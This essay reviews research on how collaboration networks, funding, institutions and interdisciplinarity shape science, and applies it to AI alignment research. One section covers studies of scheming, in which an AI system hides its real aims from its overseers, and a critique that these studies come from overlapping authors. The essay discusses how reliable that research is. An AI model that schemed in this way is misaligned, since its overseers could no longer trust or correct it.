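Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, argue that Zollman's result depends on making the problem very hard. In Zollman's simulations the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round. The researchers know that the new method's success rate is either p or 1 − p, so a batch of trials multiplies their odds by

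(p / (1 − p))^(successes − failures)

A typical batch has 501 successes and 499 failures when p is 0.501, which multiplies the odds by only 1.008. When p is 0.53, it has 530 successes and 470 failures, which multiplies the odds by about 1,350. Misleading batches, in which the better method succeeds in fewer than half of its trials, also fall from about 46% of batches to 3%.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse links shrinks as the new method's success rate rises. In groups of six, the cycle succeeded about 2 percentage points more often than the complete network when the new method worked 51% of the time, but there was effectively no difference at 53% and above. Larger groups also had less to gain from sparse links, even with Zollman's original success rates. With 100 researchers, groups connected in a cycle found the better method in every run, and completely connected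 groups found it in 99.12% of runs. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Sparse links therefore help when few people are working on a question, each collects little data at a time, and the methods are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better in this version of the model, but they describe others in which it does, such as one where researchers sometimes test the method they think is worse and one where some researchers try to promote their own view whatever the evidence.

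Rosenstock and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a field would need to know how much better the new method is before it could choose the right network, and that is what it is trying to find out. If the worry is that a good method will be dropped too soon, they would rather have some researchers keep testing it than hide results from everyone.

They do accept Zollman's explanation that sparse links help because disagreement lasts long enough for the evidence to accumulate. In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman got a similar benefit from giving researchers strong initial opinions that take more evidence to shift. In a 2025 review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman agrees that this kind of diversity matters mainly for hard problems and that slower agreement can be a serious drawback. Testing an unpopular method is also a public good. The person who does it bears the loss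 if it fails, while everyone benefits from knowing the result, so people left to themselves will probably do too little of it.

Some alignment questions may be hard because the competing methods are difficult to tell apart. If five people are comparing two ways of detecting deception in language models, and the methods perform almost equally well on small test sets, a few unlucky results could end work on the better one. But researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years can't wait a hundred times longer for a slightly more reliable answer. Keeping the links sparse would also be difficult, because alignment researchers post much of their work publicly, and someone with no co-authors may still see every result on the Alignment Forum.

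### Searching among many solutions

Researchers usually have far more than two options. Modellers often picture these options as a landscape, where each location is a possible solution and its height is how good that solution is. Someone who only walks uphill will reach the top if there is a single peak, but can get stuck on a low peak if there are many.

Lazer and Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007. Their agents copied the best solution among their contacts, or tried small changes to their own if no contact had a better one. Groups with only local links did worse at first but better in the long run, because a mediocre early solution did not spread to the whole group before someone found a better one.

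Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the idea on people in 256 web-based experiments, with groups of 16. They got the opposite result: groups did better in networks that spread information quickly. (Zollman's 2025 review lists this among the experiments in which limiting information helped, which appears to be a mistake.)

#### How people copy

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both results by changing only how agents copy each other. Its simulations placed groups of 100 agents in ten different networks and gave them a problem with many local optima. Each agent looked at the solutions of three contacts and switched only if the solution it was considering was better than its own. Sparse networks performed better when agents considered the best of the three solutions,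 while dense networks performed better when they considered the most common one.

Copying the majority slows the spread of a new solution, because one person's discovery has little influence until others adopt it. The group therefore explores for longer, and fast links help it share what it finds. Copying the best performer spreads solutions quickly and cuts exploration short, so a group that does this benefits from slower links.

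Barkoczi and Galesic infer from the published results that Mason and Watts's participants were doing something like majority copying, since they were much more likely to copy a solution when two or three neighbours had it. The simulations produced the same reversal on Mason and Watts's landscape, so a difference in copying would be enough to explain the conflict.

#### When discoveries build on each other

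*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) offers another explanation. In Mason and Watts's task, players searched a map and could jump to any point on it, so a group stuck on a low peak could still escape. Derex and Boyd designed a task in which each discovery makes the next one possible.

Groups of six people tried to cure a virus by combining ingredients, with 72 attempts each. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. To get beyond the third ingredient on either path, a group needed the third ingredient from both. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. Other groups were split into three pairs. People in these groups saw only their partner's results until halfway through, when members began occasionally visiting other pairs.

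None of the fully connected groups found the third ingredient on both paths. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined the two. The fully connected groups had higher scores early on, but on average they found their best solution after only 35 attempts. By then, everyone had advanced along the same path, and starting again on the other meant accepting lower scores for a while.

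Derex and Boyd built the benefit of variety into the task by requiring both paths, so their experiment doesn't measure how often real research benefits from variety in this way. It does show that people who see each other's successes tend to converge, even when this leads to a dead end. Separation didn't guarantee variety either, since in three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path.

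Copying an ingredient also took no effort in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group can lose skills when someone leaves, and it has fewer people to learn from. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of connection to work best there. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reports such an optimum in a model of how knowledge accumulates. The best level may also depend on the goal. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* reports another simulation, in which the average member did best with a moderate number of links, but the number of different innovations fell steadily as links were added.

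#### A competition between data scientists

The experiment closest to machine-learning research is in Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020). They recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build predictive models. In one problem, participants predicted a large company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include, which gives 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

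Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each comparing a fully connected group with a sparse one in which people saw only four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the connected groups. By the end, the sparse group had found the better solution in all eight trials. Four sparse groups found the best possible solution, and no connected group did. If the type of network made no difference, one type would do better in all eight trials in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

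People in connected and sparse groups tried new models equally often. But in the connected groups, 64% of participants copied the leading solution straight away, so their later attempts all started from that solution. Sparse groups tried 36% more distinct solutions.

This task was much more restricted than research. Participants saw a leader board but could not explain to each other why a model worked. If a change made a participant's model worse, the software restored the old version, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach a better solution. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to match Lazer and Friedman's theory, and they note that relaxing such assumptions has led to conflicting results elsewhere.

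Real colleagues can also work on a problem together before anyone has an answer to copy. In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), simulated groups that collaborated for at least one round before copying did better when fully connected than when arranged in a line. Dense connections seem to do the most harm when people mainly use them to copy finished answers.

The table brings together the conditions that favour each kind of network.

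| Condition | Sparse links do better | Dense links do better |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Many peaks, or two methods that are almost equal | One peak, or a clear winner |
| Copying | People adopt the best result they can see | People adopt what most of their contacts do |
| Path to a solution | Each discovery depends on earlier ones | Anyone can jump to any solution |
| Unpopular options | Everyone works on what looks best | Some people keep testing what they doubt |
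| Time available | Long | Short |

Alignment has features from both columns. An interpretability tool may depend on years of earlier work, which favours some separation, but most researchers think time is short, which favours more connection. Different parts of the field may therefore need different levels of connection, and no one has studied which parts need more.

### Centralised communities and replication

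Networks of real scientists are harder to study because nobody assigns the links and the right answer is often unknown. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) addressed the lack of known answers by checking published claims against a large set of automated experiments. They took 51,292 claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene, and counted a claim as replicated if the automated result went in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

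Among effects that held up across different experimental conditions, claims from a single paper replicated about 60% of the time. Claims in the most strongly supported group, with about seven papers each, replicated roughly 73% of the time, which is 45.5% more often than chance.

Two papers on the same claim disagreed about 1% of the time when they shared an author, compared with 11% when separate teams wrote them. Some of this agreement is expected, since the same people often use the same materials and methods. But it means that a second paper from the same group adds less evidence than one from a separate team.

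To test this, Danchev and colleagues looked at 2,493 claims supported by several papers each. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims whose papers had the least overlap in authors as for those with the most. If a claim with the most overlap had a 50% chance of replicating, one with the least would have an 86% chance. Claims from centralised communities, where a few people had written most of the supporting papers, also replicated less often.

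Using different methods had an almost equally large effect, with odds 6.3 times as high. Separate teams often use separate methods, so the two effects may overlap. A group that wants more reliable results might gain as much from changing its methods as from changing its co-authors. The study is observational, and claims that attract many independent teams may differ from those that only one group pursues, for instance because the effects they describe are stronger and easier to detect.

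*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the early deaths of eminent life scientists as a natural experiment to study what happens when a field loses a central figure. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different sources, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of the research, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. But a leading scientist may also influence grants, hiring and journals, and the death removes that influence along with the scientist's ties.

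A field needs some links between its researchers. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) followed eight fields as they grew. Each began as small, separate groups of co-authors, and as the field matured these merged into one connected group that included most of its researchers. Merging may help a field mature, or the groups may merge because the field has found a method that everyone wants to use. The canon that the Columbia students collected is almost fully connected, so by this standard it looks like a mature field, but that is partly because of how they searched for papers.

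### The charge that alignment is insular

Critics say that alignment researchers are too closely tied to one another and too loosely tied to everyone else. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, makes this case at length. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the funders it discusses.

#### Shared places and shared funders

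Much of the field is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Transformer argues that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth and that a few ideas can come to dominate. It gives no figures for how concentrated the field is, and no one has compared research done in these hubs with research done elsewhere.

The money is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. It belongs to a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These donors also pay for much of the training of new researchers. Transformer reports the $205 million total but not what share of the field's funding it represents.

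Zollman's example of four researchers shows how a shared funder might affect a field even if it never interferes with anyone's results. On their own, two of the four try the new treatment. Their average belief that the new treatment is better is just under one half (0.4975), so a funder who held that belief and paid only for the more promising treatment would get all four to use the old one, and the new one would never be tested. But a funder can also pay someone to work on the option that looks slightly worse, which the researchers can't easily arrange on their own. The danger comes from a funder who supports only the option that looks best. A single large donor who deliberately funds different approaches could support more variety than ten small donors who all prefer the same one.

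#### Rediscovering known methods

Transformer's main example of an idea taking over is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the older field's conferences and reinvent its methods.

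No one seems to have counted how often this happens. A researcher could sample interpretability papers, ask specialists in language processing to look for earlier versions of each method, and check whether the papers cite them. They would also need the same count from another fast-growing area for comparison, because newcomers to any field may overlook older work.

Rediscovery wastes time, but two groups that reach the same result without knowing about each other provide the kind of independent support that made claims more reliable in Danchev and colleagues' data. The field benefits only if somebody notices the match. Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups succeeded because people worked separately and then visited one another. A community that quickly copies its own leading ideas but seldom looks outside has the drawbacks of a dense network without the benefits of contact between different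 groups.

#### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Another criticism concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some ape researchers believed their animals were using signs as words, while critics thought the researchers were reading too much into a few striking examples. Summerfield and colleagues worry that people who already fear rogue AI may make the same mistake. Transformer quotes their observation that the claims about scheming are "mostly (but not exclusively) written by a small set of overlapping authors".

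Danchev and colleagues linked the same pattern to less reliable results in biology, which is some reason to take the comparison seriously. It is not evidence about whether AI systems scheme, since a close group of authors can be right. Summerfield and colleagues are asking for more rigorous studies because they think the risk is real.

This may be the easiest part of the critique to test. Researchers could list the main claims about scheming, record which authors and methods support each one, and have teams with no ties to those authors repeat the experiments on the same models. If claims from overlapping authors held up less often than the others, the worry would be justified. Company rules about access and publication would limit which experiments outsiders could repeat.

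#### The defence

Speed is the usual reason for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. That delay is a reason to publish informally, as machine-learning researchers of all kinds already do by posting preprints, but it doesn't explain why alignment researchers would collaborate mainly with one another.

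Trust is a better explanation. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, said it is much easier to take on someone you already know, because a stranger needs vetting. Familiarity reduces the time and effort it takes to find and assess a possible collaborator. But this applies only to people already in the network, so it tends to keep others out. No one has measured how much time alignment teams save this way, or how many good applicants they miss.

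Outsiders' lack of interest also contributed to the field's isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding it. Researchers who could not find an audience elsewhere built their own forums and found their own donors. Outside interest has since grown. Applications to the MATS fellowship have risen about twentyfold in three years. This brings in new people, although the programme trains them within the same community.

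Defenders can also point to the quality of criticism inside the field. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host quick, detailed discussions that are rare in academic journals, and their readers may know the subject far better than a randomly assigned conference reviewer. Safety researchers also disagree openly, as in Hendrycks's attack on interpretability. But membership of the Alignment Forum, the field's main forum, depends on gaining the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

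Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at mainstream machine-learning conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Talking only to collaborators could be a sensible way to save time, or it could lead a group to miss a method that someone else published years ago. The co-authorship studies of alignment don't show which is the case, because they record who wrote with whom but not whether the results were right.

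## Labs, universities, nonprofits and independent researchers

Most researchers talk mainly to their colleagues, so where they work strongly influences whom they write papers with. It also affects which models they can study, what they can publish and how long they can spend on an idea that may fail.

### What each setting makes easy or hard

The companies that build the strongest AI models are the best places to study them. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and hundreds of millions of dollars. University departments cannot afford that. A company researcher may be able to alter a large model's training and see how its behaviour changes, whereas a doctoral student usually has to study a smaller model or send prompts to the finished product.

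A job at a company doesn't guarantee access, though. According to Transformer, some employees say they have little more access than academics do. Fortune (2026) reports that even established labs often complain of having too little data-centre capacity for blue-sky research. If safety researchers have to compete with product teams for computing time, a project that improves the next model is probably easier to defend than one that might show the whole approach is wrong.

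Universities offer more freedom to choose problems, at least to tenured professors, who can work on something unfashionable for a decade. Students and postdoctoral researchers have to think about their supervisor and their next job application. They also earn far less than researchers at AI labs. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

People in alignment disagree, without data on either side, about how much academic freedom helps the field. Some think the central problems need researchers who work on nothing else, and that academics tend to drift towards whatever brings prestige. Others expect the hardest mathematical and philosophical questions to be solved by someone who is free to pursue them and happens to have the right knowledge.

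Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine a university's freedom with a company's speed, but most depend on a few donors. Independent researchers have the most freedom but the fewest other advantages. The table gives a rough comparison, but individual employers vary a lot.

| Setting | Models and computing | Choice of problem | Feedback | Job security | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
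| Company lab | Best access, unevenly shared | Within company priorities | Expert colleagues nearby | High pay, but priorities can change suddenly | Needs company approval |
| University | Public models and smaller experiments | Wide for professors, narrower for students | Supervisors and slow peer review | Tenure for a few, short contracts for others | Free, and careers depend on it |
| Nonprofit | Whatever grants and company agreements allow | Fairly wide, if donors agree | A small, close team | Lasts as long as the funding | Mostly free and quick |
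| Independent | Public models on a small budget | Widest | Whatever they can find | Very low | Free, often as forum posts |

These conditions should push company researchers towards extending current methods, and university and independent researchers towards new directions. There is some evidence on companies and universities, though it comes from AI research in general. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for nonprofits.

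### Company, university and mixed teams

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by company teams, university teams and teams with authors from both. It measured novelty by atypicality, a score for unusual combinations of cited sources.

University teams wrote more atypical papers, while company teams got more attention. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Companies also produced most of the best-performing models. Of the leading 2022 language and vision models in the sample, 25 came from company teams and two from university teams.

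Part of this could be due to subfield, team size or the authors' seniority, so Liang and colleagues adjusted for all three. The figures below show how far each kind of team was from the average after the adjustment.

| Team | Citations after three years (log scale) | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|
| Company only | +0.01 | −11.5 |
| University only | −0.17 | +9.5 |
| Mixed | +0.16 | +2.0 |

If the logarithms are natural ones, company papers got about 20% more citations than university papers, and mixed papers got nearly 40% more.

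The atypicality scale is harder to interpret. University teams score 21 points above company teams, but robotics papers score 46 points above papers on language processing, so subfield matters more than employer. Liang and colleagues' fit statistics imply a standard deviation of roughly 260 points among individual papers, so the gap between universities and companies is only about 0.08 standard deviations. The scores are very skewed, so typical papers may differ more than the averages suggest.

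Liang and colleagues' adjusted figures don't really support their conclusion that mixed teams behave like company teams, gaining attention but losing novelty. Mixed teams are 7.5 points below university teams in atypicality and 13.4 points above company teams, which puts them closer to university teams. Liang and colleagues also write that the citation advantage of mixed teams disappears after adjustment, but the lead over company teams shrinks by only a little more than a third. On these numbers, mixed teams look rather good, with the most citations and slightly above-average novelty.

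Who leads a mixed team also seems to matter. Papers whose first and last authors both worked at companies were the most cited and the most disruptive. The most atypical papers had a first author from a company and a last author from a university. The last author is often the senior one, so academic direction may keep these papers unusual. However, about 80% of joint papers since the early 2010s have had an academic as first author, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many of these first authors may be students working with a company mentor.

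On the disruption index, by contrast, company papers scored 42% higher on average than university papers. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies propose new model designs that make earlier ones obsolete, so later researchers stop citing them. This is a raw average without the adjustments above, and disruption scores are usually so close to zero that a 42% difference can be tiny in absolute terms. Still, whether universities do "more novel" AI research depends on the measure.

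#### Results from 2026

In *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, Hongye Zhao and colleagues measured the novelty of 16,295 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and performance metrics that each paper mentions, then scored its novelty as the share of pairs of these items that are unusually far apart in meaning. A paper that tested a method from protein chemistry on court transcripts would probably contain several such pairs.

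The average novelty score was 0.101 for university papers and 0.099 for company papers, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The odds of being among the most novel 10% were 23% higher for university papers, so if 10% of company papers reached that level, about 12% of university papers would. This result was marginally significant, and only 8% of the papers in the sample were company-only. Papers with both university and company authors did not differ significantly from company papers. Companies made more unusual combinations involving datasets, probably because they have more data.

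The gap was larger in patents, where universities averaged 0.137 and companies 0.115. But universities held only about 2% of the patents in the sample, and a university that rarely files patents may patent only its most unusual inventions.

Together with the results of Liang and colleagues, this suggests that universities have a small lead in unusual combinations, which may be clearest among the most novel papers. Neither dataset goes beyond 2022, so they provide little evidence about how companies work now.

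*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that AI preprints with both company and university authors appear at only 23% to 37% of the rate expected if authors teamed up at random. Some shortfall would appear even without a divide between companies and universities, because people mostly write with colleagues at the same institution. If universities were split into two arbitrary groups, papers joining those groups would also be rarer than under random mixing. A better comparison would be with how often authors from two different universities write together.

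### When researchers move to companies

Several studies follow researchers who move between universities and companies, because comparing papers from the two does not show whether the differences come from the employer or from the people who work there.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay is an obvious reason. By 2021, the top 1% of earners made about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars.

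After a permanent move to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics hold any. The chance of getting a patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, while the chance of publishing a paper fell by thirty.

By 2019, industry had 68% of the researchers but only 32% of the papers. University researchers therefore produced about four and a half times as many papers per person as industry researchers. Many people disappear from a co-authorship network when they move to a company, even if they work with more colleagues there, which would make companies look more isolated than they are.

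In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top technology firm within the next one to three years by two to six percentage points. Because people publish less after moving, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce public research by about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science.

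The papers that do appear may also be less original. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved to industry. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on disruption, the study covered 143,000 researchers, whose work became less cited, less disruptive and less novel the longer they stayed in industry.

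This can be consistent with the finding that company papers are more cited and more disruptive, if companies hire people who were already exceptional. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that young, highly cited academics from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Someone who changes jobs just after the best paper of their career will probably do less well afterwards, wherever they go. Companies may also keep some of their best work private, so the quality of published papers could fall even if the quality of the research doesn't.

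None of these studies looks at alignment researchers separately. Moving to a company may hurt their papers less if the company sees safety research as good for its reputation, or more if the results embarrass it.

### Company review of publications

Most large companies check what their researchers plan to publish, and they sometimes have good reasons to, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous details private. People disagree about how far the checks go.

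A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound. Another former OpenAI researcher said that optimistic claims about AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. But Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects this would be harder now.

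Review can affect research even if the company never blocks a paper. The former employee said it "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because few people want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. Suppose a researcher can either refine a safeguard, with a 95% chance that the company will approve the paper, or look for ways the safeguard fails, with a 40% chance. A researcher who cares only about publishing would choose the second project only if it seemed more than about 2.4 times as valuable. An unpublished result might still lead the company to fix the safeguard, but nobody outside the company could check it or build on it.

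Google DeepMind has reportedly become stricter about publishing too. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about tougher vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer papers, which underlie nearly all current language models.

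The most worrying allegation for alignment is that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Researchers made this allegation, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If half of all tests of a safeguard find a flaw and only the other half are published, outsiders will think the safeguard always works. However, all three outlets were retelling the same Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

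DeepMind replied, as summarised on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that telling researchers early what they can publish saves them wasted effort. This more or less concedes the former OpenAI employee's point, since researchers save that effort by not starting some projects.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that one of the two, Tom Cunningham, went to the nonprofit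 METR. Such a move can carry knowledge from a company to a nonprofit, although a confidentiality agreement may limit how much.

Pressure on staff may also reduce collaboration with outsiders, even if a company doesn't forbid it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said that their treatment could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). This is a prediction by people in a dispute with their former employer.

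### Working alone

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) used later citations to judge the success of more than half a million patents, and found that people who invented alone had more failures and fewer breakthroughs than teams. This contradicts a popular theory that people who work alone have more of both because they take bigger gambles. People with no organisation behind them did especially badly.

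Singh and Fleming think collaboration reduces failures because colleagues reject bad ideas before anyone spends much time on them. They think it also makes outstanding results more likely, because colleagues bring different knowledge, which gives a team more ideas to combine.

This conflicts with evidence that solo authors are over-represented among the most disruptive papers. The studies use different measures, and patents differ from papers. An inventor without an employer may also have less money to develop and promote an invention, which would reduce citations even if the idea were just as good.

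Working alone is less of a handicap when a problem is hard to split up. In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) used patents from 1985 to 2009 and found that lone inventors were at a disadvantage in technical inventions but not in design patents, which protect how a product looks. A design has to work as a whole, so dividing it among several people takes a lot of coordination and saves little effort. Lone inventors also fared better relative to teams on technical inventions that were hard to divide.

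Chan and colleagues also found that lone inventors benefited more than teams from past collaboration. On problems that are hard to divide, this experience could help them outperform teams. If the same holds in alignment, a theorist who has spent several years in a good research group might be the best candidate for independent work, while a new graduate who wants to run large experiments would be a poor one.

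#### The dispute in alignment

People who work in alignment have their own views about independent research. These are practitioner opinions, and no one has measured which is right.

Many people believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation, partly because they get too little feedback. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post by a founder of Apollo Research, calls independent research a temporary solution for a small number of people. It argues that grants are hard to get, that very few people with a family or an established career will take the risk, and that most people find working in a team more productive and more fun. The writer had recently started an organisation and admits to being biased.

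Others think that most of the best alignment work comes from independent researchers and organisations of three or four people. They accept that many independent researchers never make progress. But they complain that people at larger organisations who get stuck on a hard problem tend to move into routine engineering, which produces steady output of doubtful value. They also say that some people who joined AI companies to work on alignment now mostly make the models more capable.

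The two camps disagree partly because one describes the average independent researcher and the other describes where the best work comes from, so both could be right. The second camp also groups independents with tiny organisations, whereas Singh and Fleming would count three people working together as a team. So someone could believe that groups of three do the best work in the field and still think that working alone is a handicap.

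It is also hard to judge independent researchers fairly, because the successful ones often take a job or start an organisation, and their later work is credited to that organisation. In a fair test, specialists would rate pieces of research without knowing who wrote them, and each piece would then be matched to where its author was working when they had the idea. The test would also have to include people who produced nothing. About a fifth of the field's technical staff work in organisations of five people or fewer, so those organisations would have to produce well over a fifth of the best work before anyone could attribute their success to being small.

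### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a long task by itself, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and analysing the results. In July 2026, The Information reported an OpenAI researcher's claim that the company's GPT-5.6 model was better at AI research than most human interns. A lone researcher with several agents may therefore be able to take on a project that used to need a team.

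The use of AI agents complicates studies of team size. In most of the papers behind the existing evidence, people did nearly all the work, so the number of authors was at least a rough guide to the amount of labour. A solo paper from late 2026 might represent one person's work alone or that work plus thousands of hours by agents. Unless authors report how they used agents, future researchers could easily mistake the effect of agents' work for an advantage of small teams.

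How much AI agents help a lone researcher depends on which parts of the work the agents do well. They may be better at running experiments than at thinking of new ones, and they could rely on existing ideas or settle for a first attempt.

If so, agents would resemble the supporting members of a hierarchical team more than its leaders. The researcher would have much more labour available, but would still have to find new ideas and recognise bad ones. An agent that couldn't tell when its own work was weak would also be a poor replacement for a critical colleague. Agents might then do more to help independents finish projects than to help them choose good ones.

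Researchers may also all end up working on the same things. *AI Expands Scientists’ Impact but Contracts Science’s Focus* (2024), which appeared in revised form in *Nature* in 2026, draws on a database of 109.8 million papers published since 1980. Scientists who used AI tools published more and got more citations, but as a group they covered a narrower range of topics. In the *Nature* version, the range shrank by about 5%, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. A likely reason is that AI tools are most useful where data is already plentiful, so they draw people towards well-studied questions.

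Most of the papers in that study came out before agents could do much research, so the effect may now be larger or smaller. Agents could narrow research in a new way if many researchers ask the same few models for ideas. Two people who have never met or read each other's work might then pursue the same approach. They would look independent in a co-authorship network, and keeping research groups apart would preserve less variety than expected.

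Not everyone has the same agents, either. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026. In November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' newest internal models were too powerful to release safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. If researchers inside these companies can use such models, they have better assistants than anyone else. Independent researchers could then fall further behind them, even while getting far more done than they did a year ago.

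Alignment researchers need to study the models themselves. An outside researcher who wants to test an unreleased model needs permission from the company that built it and may need a co-author who works there. That would add links between companies and researchers elsewhere, but it could also give the company a say over what the outside researcher publishes.

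## What interdisciplinary collaboration gains and costs

Even a researcher with good colleagues and plenty of computing power may lack an idea that people in another discipline have used for decades. Alignment researchers have reason to look for such ideas, because psychologists, economists and lawyers also study deception, incentives and supervision. But the research on whether interdisciplinary work helps is confusing, partly because people use "interdisciplinary" to mean three different things.

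The hypothetical paper discussed earlier, which adapts a technique from the psychology of lying to detect deceptive answers from a language model, could involve three kinds of interdisciplinarity. The team is interdisciplinary if a computer scientist and a psychologist write the paper together. The paper is interdisciplinary if it cites both literatures, even if both authors are computer scientists who have read some psychology. An author is interdisciplinary if they trained in both subjects. One of these can occur without the others. For example, a psychologist who joins only to recruit test subjects makes the team interdisciplinary but may not add any references to the paper.

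Interdisciplinary work isn't always novel. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which overlaps with materials science, a field that combines physics with chemistry and engineering. Work that joins these fields is interdisciplinary but routine.

### Mostly familiar sources and a few unusual ones

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of references in a paper, noted which two journals the pair came from, and counted how often all papers that year had cited those two journals together. Their null model shuffled the citations many times while keeping the number to and from each paper the same. Each pair of journals got a score:

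z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A positive score means people cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict. In 1980, *Tetrahedron*, a chemistry journal, scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper then gets two numbers. The median score of its pairs shows how conventional most of its sources are, and the 10th-percentile score shows whether it also contains some unusual pairs. Suppose the paper on deceptive answers has 20 references, which form 190 pairs, and that papers rarely cite machine-learning and psychology journals together.

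| Psychology references | Pairs that cross disciplines | Median pair | 10th-percentile pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | Familiar | Familiar |
| 2 of 20 | 36 | Familiar | Unusual |
| 10 of 20 | 100 | Unusual | Unusual |

Two references out of twenty are therefore enough to make a mostly conventional paper count as having an unusual element.

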